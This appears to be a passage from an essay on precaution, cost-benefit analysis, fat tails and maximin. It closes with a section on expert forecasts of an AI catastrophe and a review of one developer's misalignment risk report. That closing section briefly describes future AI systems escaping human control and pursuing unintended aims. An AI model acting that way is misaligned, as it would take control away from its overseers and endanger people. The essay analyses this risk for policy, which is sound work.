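- Wait, then launch only if it is safe: 95(1 − p) = 95 − 95p

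Waiting is better when 1,005p exceeds 5, or when p is above about 0.5%. If the government could only choose between launching now and never launching, it should launch as long as p is below about 9%. Between 0.5% and 9%, launching now passes a simple cost-benefit test but is worse than waiting. At 2%, for example, launching now is worth 78 and waiting is worth 93.1. These calculations assume no risk aversion.

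The result depends heavily on how much the government learns during the year. If tests would catch only half of all harmful products, the threshold doubles to about 1%. If the government would learn nothing, waiting only delays the benefit, so it should launch at once if p is below 9% and never launch if p is above that.

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Suppose going without the product for a year brings a 5% chance of an epidemic that would cause a loss of 300, for an expected loss of 15. The threshold then rises to about 2%. And if the government could withdraw a harmful product early enough to reduce the harm from 1,000 to 100, it could launch at any p below about 5% and learn from experience.

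| Circumstances | Waiting is best when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| A year reveals whether the product is safe | 0.5% |
| A year exposes only half of harmful products | 1% |
| A year reveals the truth but may bring an epidemic | 2% |
| A year reveals the truth, and early withdrawal limits the harm | 5% |
| A year teaches nothing | Never |

A regulator who invokes option value should therefore be able to say what she will learn from the delay. She also has to look for irreversible losses on both sides, as Sunstein acknowledges. In climate policy, carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that waits for better evidence before cutting emissions gives up the option of a cooler climate. But money spent on replacing power stations cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. A country can "wait and see" by cutting emissions or by delaying the spending,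 and option value supports whichever policy preserves the more valuable choice.

### The dismal theorem

The calculations so far have treated the catastrophe as one outcome with one probability. Real disasters vary in size, and the expected loss is a sum over all the possible sizes, each weighted by its probability. If the sizes follow a bell curve, the chance of an extreme outcome falls so fast that an analyst can ignore the far end, or "tail", of the distribution. With a fat tail, the chance falls more slowly, and the largest disasters may make up most of the sum.

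Feedback is one source of fat tails. Scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.2 °C without any feedback, and by 1.2/(1 − g) °C with feedbacks of combined strength g. The warming is 3 °C if g is 0.6. It falls to 2 °C if g is 0.4, but rises to 6 °C if g is 0.8 and to 12 °C if g is 0.9. A small, symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore skews the uncertainty about the warming toward high values.

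The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought this made the usual economic analysis of climate change unreliable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he started from 22 studies of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, then added an estimate for gases that warming itself would release, such as methane from thawing permafrost. These gases increase g by only 0.067, which turns 3 °C of warming into 3.6 °C but 10 °C into more than 22 °C. He arrived at a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance of warming above 20 °C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". Climate scientists have since narrowed the range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably bring between 2.5 °C and 4 °C of warming, not counting some of the slower feedbacks that worried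 Weitzman.

His theoretical argument doesn't depend on those numbers. Suppose economists knew that future changes in consumption followed a bell curve but had to estimate its width from past data. The true width might be greater than their estimate. Allowing for that turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as the bell curve's. The underlying difficulty is that rare events leave few observations, so we can learn least from past data about the outcomes that matter most.

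Fat tails can make expected harm grow without limit when combined with a standard assumption about welfare, that people suffer more from each further loss as they get poorer. A common version sets the harm of having only a fraction c of present consumption at 1/c − 1. The harm is 1 for losing half and 3 for losing three-quarters, and it roughly doubles with each further halving. Total expected harm then depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. The table below shows each harm multiplied by its probability in per cent. The chance of being left with half is 1% in both columns, but each further halving is a quarter as likely as the last in one column and 60% as likely in the other.

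| Consumption left | Harm | Each halving a quarter as likely | Each halving 60% as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Total down to 1/128 | | 2.6 | 23 |
| Total down to 1/1,024 | | 2.7 | 49 |

The total in the quarter column settles at about 2.7 because the worst outcomes add little to it. In the 60% column, each worse outcome adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

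Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, under his assumptions, expected harm grows without limit as larger shocks are included. In his model, harm grows exponentially with the size of the shock, while the probability falls only as a power of its size, so this happens however much data economists have. Strictly, the infinite quantity is the present value of one extra unit of future consumption. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything now to make the future slightly safer.

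Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and avoided it by assuming a floor below which consumption can't fall, set by something like a value of statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The last two rows of the table use floors close to these. Moving from the higher floor to the lower one makes almost no difference to the total when the probabilities fall quickly, but doubles it when they fall slowly. The total is now finite, but it depends on a value nobody knows.

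### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the cost-benefit analysis of climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that it applied. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) uses building codes to separate two situations. Suppose planners keep houses 100 metres from a geological fault because of the worst earthquake they expect in a century, then consider the worst in a thousand years, in ten thousand, and so on. If the safe distance grows but eventually levels off, rare earthquakes matter, but the planners can still choose a distance. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing without limit, no best policy exists. Only this second case, strong tail dominance, corresponds to the dismal theorem, and Nordhaus found no convincing example of it.

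One of Nordhaus's objections is that fat tails alone do not produce Weitzman's result, which also depends on how fat the tails are and how fast the harm grows, as the table shows. He also thinks Weitzman's formula for harm is absurd at the extreme. It treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in a hundred billion billion. Societies in fact tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

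He also tried to show that the tails of climate change are not fat enough. He used 400,000 years of ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 11 °C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and suggested ignoring anything above 12 °C. He then looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large declines were surprisingly common, but their probability fell quickly with size. He calculated that a tail like that would give an infinite result only if people had a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4, while Weitzman's preferred value was 2.

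The ice-core argument is less conclusive than it seems. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already replied to an earlier version of it that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows what warming on that scale would do to civilisation. The history of national disasters has a similar gap. Every country in Nordhaus's data could still trade with a functioning world and receive aid from it, and his most extreme observations all came from Liberia. The 57 years of records don't include a global collapse, the kind of event Weitzman said nobody could learn about from records.

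The asteroid objection is stronger. Weitzman responded that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same formula for welfare, so if the formula can't be trusted in extreme conditions, neither can standard results that depend on it. He also pointed out that economists had chosen their usual formula for the damage from warming largely because it was familiar. Another formula that fits the evidence on mild warming equally well can justify much stricter limits on emissions, even without any uncertainty. These points show that the standard analysis is fragile, but they don't refute the asteroid objection to the theorem.

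Perhaps Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem includes no policies. A catastrophe that nothing can prevent may dominate the expected loss and still have no bearing on what to do. An official needs to know how much a precaution reduces the danger, which the theorem doesn't show. Nordhaus had also argued in 2009 that people might learn of an approaching climate catastrophe early enough to stop it. Farber considers this version of the case for waiting too optimistic, because abrupt changes in the climate might leave little time to respond.

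Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their dispute suggests. In a later symposium with Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics. Nordhaus called tail events "sometimes of extreme importance". They still disagreed greatly about how much the tail should change climate policy. Pindyck, who allowed for extreme outcomes but assumed thin tails, found a case for only moderate cuts in emissions.

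### Does cost-benefit analysis still discipline fear?

Sunstein relies on cost-benefit analysis to keep frightened people from spending without limit on unlikely disasters, and it works for most of the risks regulators deal with. Even on the alarming estimate, Alar would have caused no more than about 6,200 cancers, so imagining a worse outcome could not change the result of the analysis much. Weitzman agrees that when a danger affects only a small part of what a society has, its unlikely, extreme outcomes are not a serious concern.

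The calculation constrains the analyst much less when the danger is open-ended. In the 60% column of the table, an analyst who dislikes regulation can choose the floor that gives a total of 23, while a frightened one can choose the floor that gives 49. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and no data will settle which floor is right. Outcomes that leave less than a sixteenth of consumption make up about four-fifths of the total of 49. Someone who thinks mainly about the worst outcomes of such a danger may therefore be weighing probabilities correctly, even though she looks like one of Sunstein's examples of probability neglect.

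However, people can't automatically invoke the theorem for every disaster they fear. Weitzman listed about half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" besides climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems, and argued that each needs its own assessment. He was not very worried about asteroids, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to judge a huge impact thousands of times less likely over two centuries than his climate catastrophe. He was also fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, because evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes, making it implausible that a plant bred for human tastes would overrun wild ones. Critics can check the evidence for these arguments, though Weitzman admitted that his comparison with climate change rested partly on "raw intuition".

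He called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and saw that it could lead to the same trouble as the strong principle. He asked whether it would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of nuclear power or of engineering the climate. If both acting and not acting have an infinite expected loss, expected value can't rank them. He advised being neither "overawed" nor "underawed", which means still doing the analysis but showing how much the answer changes with the floor and the tail. An official can then at least see whether her problem is more like the quarter column or the 60% column.

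### Is the narrower principle anything new?

Most of catastrophic-harm precaution is cost-benefit analysis done properly. Cost-benefit analysis already requires an analyst to count the expected deaths from an unlikely explosion and the collapse of the city around it. Option value is also part of the method, since deciding whether to launch or wait means comparing the expected value of each. It looks like a separate principle only because analysts often compare acting now with never acting.

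The premium for risk aversion goes beyond ordinary practice, since agencies that add up the value of statistical lives treat 100,000 deaths as 100,000 times as bad as one. But economists have built risk aversion into their models for decades, and Weitzman's theorem itself uses standard expected-utility theory. An analyst who adopts a premium that rises gradually with the size of the loss doesn't need a separate category of catastrophe, and so doesn't have to decide whether 5,000 deaths are enough to trigger the principle. Rheinberger and Treich likewise treat catastrophe as a matter of degree. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but its possible outcomes are more spread out between very good and very bad.

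The principle mostly adds procedural requirements. A regulator following it must look for catastrophic outcomes even when the most likely outcome is harmless, and must justify putting off a precaution. Weitzman wanted a similar rule for economists, who would have to explain why the tail doesn't matter before leaving it out. These rules can change decisions without changing the theory, because analysts tend to omit what is hard to measure and politicians tend to delay whatever they can.

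The regulator also has to look for catastrophes that the precaution itself could cause. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes "causes far more serious problems than it solves". If the chemical plant makes most of a country's chlorine, and closing it would create a 1 in 50,000 chance of a cholera epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss from closing it is two deaths, twice the expected loss from leaving it open.

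## Should the worst case decide when no probabilities can be given?

The chemical plant was an easy case because someone could estimate the two dangers at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000. Without such figures, an official can't compare expected deaths or calculate a premium for risk aversion. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and adds that decision science has no agreed solution. Maximin is one candidate, since it requires only a ranking of the outcomes.

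### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would follow maximin, and would therefore judge each possible society by how well its worst-off members live. He didn't recommend the rule for everyday decisions. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

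- The person choosing has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
- She cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The options she rejects could have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

When the second and third conditions both hold, she has almost nothing to gain from gambling and a great deal to lose, so she hardly needs to know the missing probability.

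In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to rebuild the precautionary principle. He imagines a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or are shot, and option B, where you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin you choose B, because its worst outcome is better than A's. If you knew that A would pay out in all but one case in ten million, and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, you might prefer A. But if you know nothing about the chances, an extra $50 isn't a good enough reason to risk your life.

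Gardiner's "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" calls for precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic. He thinks climate change qualifies because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the controversy over climate policy is about whether these conditions hold, not about the principle.

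Clarke (2009) points out in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's principle compares the worst outcomes of all the options instead of judging one activity at a time. It therefore avoids the paralysis that defeats the strong precautionary principle. It can still leave the choice undecided if nobody can say which worst outcome is worse. Clarke's example is a choice between a policy that might lead to extreme warming and one that might lead to extreme famine.

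### Is the principle trivial?

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses four objections to maximin: the argument for it is trivial, it assumes infinite risk aversion, Knightian uncertainty does not exist, and such uncertainty is rare. He thinks the last objection is the strongest.

The charge of triviality concerns Rawls's second condition. If people could pay $1 to remove a catastrophic risk of unknown probability, they obviously should, and they need no philosophical argument to see this. Real precautions usually cost much more. Sunstein finds it implausible that anyone should care "very little" about the cost of eliminating the worst climate scenarios, since much more expensive energy would probably increase unemployment and poverty.

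Clarke makes a similar point about genetically modified crops, another of Gardiner's examples. Supporters hope these crops will give the whole world a secure food supply. Gardiner suggests that opponents who doubt this, or who think other methods would work as well, are really arguing that the gains matter little. Clarke finds this implausible, because people who propose another route to food security evidently care about it. But if another route is available, we would lose little by giving up the crops, which does satisfy Rawls's condition. The argument that the crops probably won't work, however, depends on how likely the gains are, and the principle was supposed to work without probabilities.

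One way to avoid triviality is to drop the second condition. Sunstein did this in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005), arguing that maximin makes sense against uncertain dangers of catastrophe even when it is expensive. He thought every country should certainly pay $2 million, or roughly $400 million in all, if that would remove the catastrophic risks of global warming. But he was unwilling to halve living standards worldwide without a demonstrable and "not-so-low" probability of catastrophe. That requirement is awkward because maximin is meant for cases in which nobody can demonstrate a probability. In 2024 he wrote that the case for following maximin at great cost is "not obviously right".

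Requiring threats to be realistic also causes difficulty. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, observes that scholars on all sides accept some such limit. But Sunstein notes that calling an outcome unrealistic already assigns it a very low probability. The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate realism from probability by testing whether a threat is scientifically plausible, for example because it has a precedent or fits with what scientists already know. This gives officials something other than a probability to examine. However, Clarke reports that Gardiner himself admits he has no principled way to distinguish realistic threats from unrealistic ones.

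### Must a follower of maximin be infinitely afraid of risk?

The second objection is that only someone with an unlimited aversion to risk would follow maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of Rawls's book, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but to take it she has to catch a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so under maximin she must stay, however good the Chicago job and however safe the plane. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

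Sunstein answers that such examples assume known probabilities, which maximin's defenders say are missing in the cases they have in mind. The New Yorker, for instance, knows that crashes are very rare. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambling at known odds, and a person who doesn't know the odds may choose the option with the least bad worst case without being especially afraid of gambling.

This reply protects maximin only where almost nothing is known about the probabilities. The New Yorker may not know the exact chance of a crash, but she knows it is tiny. Sunstein accepts that the objection regains its force when regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%. Under maximin they would have to eliminate that risk at almost any price. The rule is therefore hard to defend wherever experts can agree on a low upper limit for the probability, even if they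 can't estimate it more precisely.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

Some economists deny that uncertainty in Knight's sense exists. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Harsanyi illustrates the idea by offering you a choice between $100 if candidate X wins an election and $100 if X loses. Refusing both bets would waste a free chance to win $100. If you take the first, you are acting as if X has at least a 50% chance of winning, and if you take the second, you are acting as if X has at most a 50% chance.

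As a Bayesian, Harsanyi treats probabilities as degrees of belief and recommends maximising expected utility even when the evidence is thin. Bayesians can prove that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency rules acts as if she were using some set of probabilities. One rule is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Harsanyi concludes that an official who follows maximin has not avoided choosing probabilities. In his view, she acts as if the worst case were certain or nearly so, and she is responsible for the results.

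Sunstein replies that people can make choices that imply probabilities without knowing the odds. An observer could calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, if you bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn that holds blue and green balls in unknown proportions, your bet is not evidence of those proportions. Sunstein also quotes Jon Elster's remark that we can always elicit such probabilities from people but should not conclude that it is rational to act on them.

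This is a better answer to Friedman than to Harsanyi, who claims that a consistent person must act on some odds, not that choices reveal the true ones. But Harsanyi overstates what a single choice implies. A ministry that bans the insecticide, accepting 40 fever deaths to avoid a possible 1,000 cancer deaths, acts as if the chance of cancer is above 4%, which is far from certainty. Only a ministry that would still ban it if the fever killed 990 people would be treating cancer as at least 99% likely. Maximin would require the ban even then, since 990 deaths are fewer than 1,000. Harsanyi's argument is therefore strong against maximin as a general rule, but much weaker against using it when the precaution gives up little.

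The Bayesian argument is also useful to officials, who can ask whether they would defend the probabilities their decisions imply. For example, when Elster applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983, he dismissed sun, wind and water as no more than "interesting side options" because the doubts about them were too great. Sunstein asks what probability that dismissal implied. An analyst can refuse to estimate the chance of a nuclear disaster and still, without noticing, make a confident guess about solar power.

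The last objection is that Knightian uncertainty is rare, and Sunstein largely agrees. Regulators deal repeatedly with food safety, accidents at work and air pollution, so they have records to estimate probabilities from. For newer dangers they can often give a range. As an illustration, he suggests that the chance of a catastrophic outcome from a pandemic or climate change might lie between 2% and 30%. His only reply to the objection is that exotic cases of Knightian uncertainty do arise and that we are living with some of them.

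### Break-even analysis and the size of the payoffs

A range is often enough for a decision. In break-even analysis, a regulator works out how large an unknown quantity would have to be to justify a measure, then judges only whether it is that large. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Nobody can assign probabilities within that range, but even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator should adopt the rule. Similarly, she should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion.

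These cases are easy because the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. Suppose instead that the cybersecurity rule will bring either $50 million or $5 billion in benefits. It then breaks even when the chance of the larger benefit is about 1%, so the regulator needs to know only whether the chance is higher than that. The method fails if she can't judge this. It also fails in Sunstein's extreme case, in which a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion or more.

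He thinks regulators can still compare the sizes of the possible gains and losses. One option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first, but the second looks better if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. Maximin becomes much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

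Sunstein also imagines a technology that would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. Maximin favours the ban, which seems absurd if society can easily bear the loss. In such a case he would consider maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

The table below shows how likely the bad outcome would have to be for the cautious option to have the higher expected value, assuming the same event causes the worst outcome of both options. The middle row is Sunstein's first example with a far worse loss.

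| Cautious option | Riskier option | Caution has the better expected value if the chance of the bad outcome exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or −5 | 15 or −6 | 83% |
| 10 or −5 | 15 or −1,000 | 0.5% |
| Ban: no gain or loss | Gain of $2 billion or loss of $10 million | 99.5% |

Maximin favours the cautious option in every row. Sunstein's comparison of payoffs distinguishes the middle row from the other two. It requires no estimate of the probability, but it does involve some assumptions about it. Someone who takes the riskier option in the first row is assuming that the chance of the bad outcome is below 83%. This is a modest assumption that most people would make without much evidence.

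The comparison does require people to judge, at least roughly, how much better or worse one outcome is than another, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Sunstein cites a defence of maximin by the economist David Kelsey. Critics say that people who follow maximin give up large gains to avoid small losses. Kelsey answers that if people can only rank the outcomes, "large" and "small" have no meaning. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually do more than rank outcomes, but he accepts that they might struggle to compare the losses from a pandemic with those from an enormously expensive effort to control it.

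Another way to decide without evidence is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Harsanyi does this when he imagines people choosing a society without knowing their place in it. Sunstein calls the assumption arbitrary, and its results can depend on how the outcomes are divided. If an official lists the possible effects of a chemical as "harmless" and "harmful", the assumption gives it a 50% chance of being harmless. If she divides "harmful" into "mildly harmful" and "deadly", the chance falls to a third, although she has learned nothing about the chemical.

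### Precautions that might fail

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised an example, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to compare maximin with another rule. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about why. An official can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. The treatment might save the lake, or the lake might recover or die whether or not it is treated. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm the treatment would do to animals that drink the water.

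| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. The other rule, minimax regret, favours adding the iron acetate. "Regret" here means how much worse an outcome is than the best the official could have achieved in the same circumstances. If only the treatment would have saved the lake, doing nothing leaves her with a regret of 12 − 5 = 7, whereas her greatest possible regret from the treatment is 5. Like Sunstein's comparison of payoffs, the rule works only if she can compare the sizes of the outcomes. Its supporters like that it counts missed benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case.

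But many people would call the treatment the precaution, and maximin rules it out because it might not work. The same reasoning counts against any costly measure that makes a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible. If a town builds a sea wall, a flood could still go over it, and the residents would then lose the money spent on the wall as well as the town. Strictly applied, maximin therefore favours not building the wall. Its defenders usually describe precautions as eliminating the worst case, but few real precautions do.

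### What else may be lost

Even a precaution that eliminates the worst case may be a bad choice. It may cost too much, as halving the world's living standards might, or it may prevent something wonderful. Rowell (2021), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, complains that policymakers can draw on a large literature about disasters but none about "miracles", such as a cure for cancer or an end to diseases carried by mosquitoes. If nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe or of a miracle, it is hard to justify considering only the catastrophe. The option value of waiting may still favour caution, because a country that delays a miracle can often have it later, while some catastrophes are permanent. However, delaying a cure would still harm the people who die before it arrives.

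A precaution can also create an unknown danger. Suppose a government bans a new vaccine because nobody can rule out terrible long-term effects. The virus then keeps spreading, and nobody can rule out a terrible mutation either. Maximin now supports the ban only if the vaccine's worst case is worse than the mutation's.

Sunstein's last worry is about the number of conceivable catastrophes. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. It also faces the same number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities between 1% and 90%. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on the first group. It might have nothing left after dealing with one hazard in that group, and would then be defenceless against an extremely bad event with a 90% chance of happening. Its worst case also won't have improved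 if several of the remaining hazards are as bad as the one it removed.

### Giving the worst case extra weight

These problems arise largely because maximin gives all the weight to the worst outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak would give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does, but would still count the good ones. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) identifies two possible reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, under which people who lack precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which can justify caution even when the probabilities are known.

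Aversion to ambiguity leads to a milder rule than maximin if officials can give a range of probabilities. If the chance that the insecticide causes cancer is between 1% and 10%, a pessimistic ministry would use 10% and ban it, because 10% is above the break-even point of 4%. If the range is 1% to 3%, the ministry would use 3% and permit the insecticide, but maximin would still ban it.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains risk-avoidance with a choice of career. Law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and failure in either is worth nothing. The expected values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better. A cautious person might instead weight each success by the square of its probability, which makes law worth 0.98 and music only 0.1. For music to win under this weighting, success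 as a musician would have to be worth about 98 instead of 10.

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. She argues that policymakers should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude when they don't know how the people affected feel about risk. Since climate policy affects future people whom nobody can consult, she concludes that governments should accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* defends risk-avoidance as a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to ambiguity. But risk-avoidance can't replace maximin where nobody has a probability, because a rule that multiplies by the square of a probability can't be applied without one.

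### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein has become more doubtful about maximin. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he called it an appealing rule "whenever uncertainty is present". In *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, with four exceptions. In two of them, eliminating the worst case may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, because the worst case is either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but bad enough to dominate the expected value. The third exception covers fat tails, and only the fourth depends on Knightian uncertainty.

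For that fourth case, the 2024 article describes when maximin makes most sense:

- The worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other.
- The options do not differ hugely in what society might gain.
- Following maximin does not cause extremely large losses.

These conditions are looser than Rawls's because they can hold even when people care a good deal about what they give up. Sunstein finds some indirect support in experiments on how people would distribute income. Most participants chose the highest average income that left nobody below a decent minimum, over both the highest average overall and the best result for the poorest. This suggests that people will give up some average income to avoid the worst outcomes, but without giving that goal absolute priority. Distributing income is rather different, though, from protecting a whole society against disaster.

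The conditions settle Gardiner's choice between $100 and $50, but not a version in which option A might pay $10 million. Many people would still refuse to risk being shot, while others would want to know more about the gun. Sunstein says that no simple rule covers the hardest cases and that decision theory can't supply the judgement they require. He considers strong precautions reasonable if a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it", because they will at least sleep better at night.

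## Is fear of an AI catastrophe a case of probability neglect?

People who fear an AI catastrophe usually have in mind one in which future AI systems escape human control, or help someone build a terrible weapon, and a large part of humanity dies. Sunstein is lenient about excessive precautions only when nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe. But a critic who accuses people of probability neglect needs a probability, because the critic has to show that the odds are low and that people would worry roughly as much if the odds were even lower.

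If the odds of an AI catastrophe are not low, strong concern may be proportionate. If people think the odds are 20% when they are really 0.1%, but would worry less if they learned the true figure, they have misjudged the probability without neglecting it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) come close to making the accusation of probability neglect. They compare one argument for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent every future life. On that view, they write, the risk should be "everyone's top priority all the time", no matter how small its probability.

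Probability neglect, as Sunstein describes it, differs from Pascal's argument because frightened people never multiply the loss by its probability, while the person who makes Pascal's argument does and finds that an enormous loss outweighs any probability, however small. Someone worried about AI can avoid that result as Weitzman did, by putting a finite value on civilisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example in which insensitivity to probability leads to complacency. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. If an official treats both 15% and 0.015% as simply "small", she is neglecting probability in a way that makes her worry too little.

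### What do experts think the odds are?

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about the risk of a catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%.

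The institute had held a longer tournament in 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting other events) spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Its *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% on one of the survey's four versions of the question.

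| Survey | Outcome | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | AI experts, if progress is slow | 2% |
| | | AI experts, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | AI experts | 12% |
| | | Superforecasters | 2.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| | | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
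| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar, mostly with no date | AI researchers | 5% to 10% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure very close to zero. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor object that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply to that survey. AI Impacts points out that all four versions of the question produced similar answers, which makes it less likely that one odd wording produced the result but does not address the objection about who replied.

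Some headline figures concern disasters much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and at $10 million per statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths.

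Whether 2% counts as low depends on the comparison. A 2% chance that at least a tenth of people die gives a person alive at the time at least a 1 in 500 chance of being among them. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is about 1 in 260. The Supreme Court gave a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer as an example of a risk that might be large enough to regulate, and by that standard none of the medians is low. A critic who says the odds are negligible is therefore agreeing with the most sceptical forecasters. Those forecasters may be right, but they need an argument against the rest.

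### Risk now and risk later

A critic might reply that people who examine actual AI systems are less alarmed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

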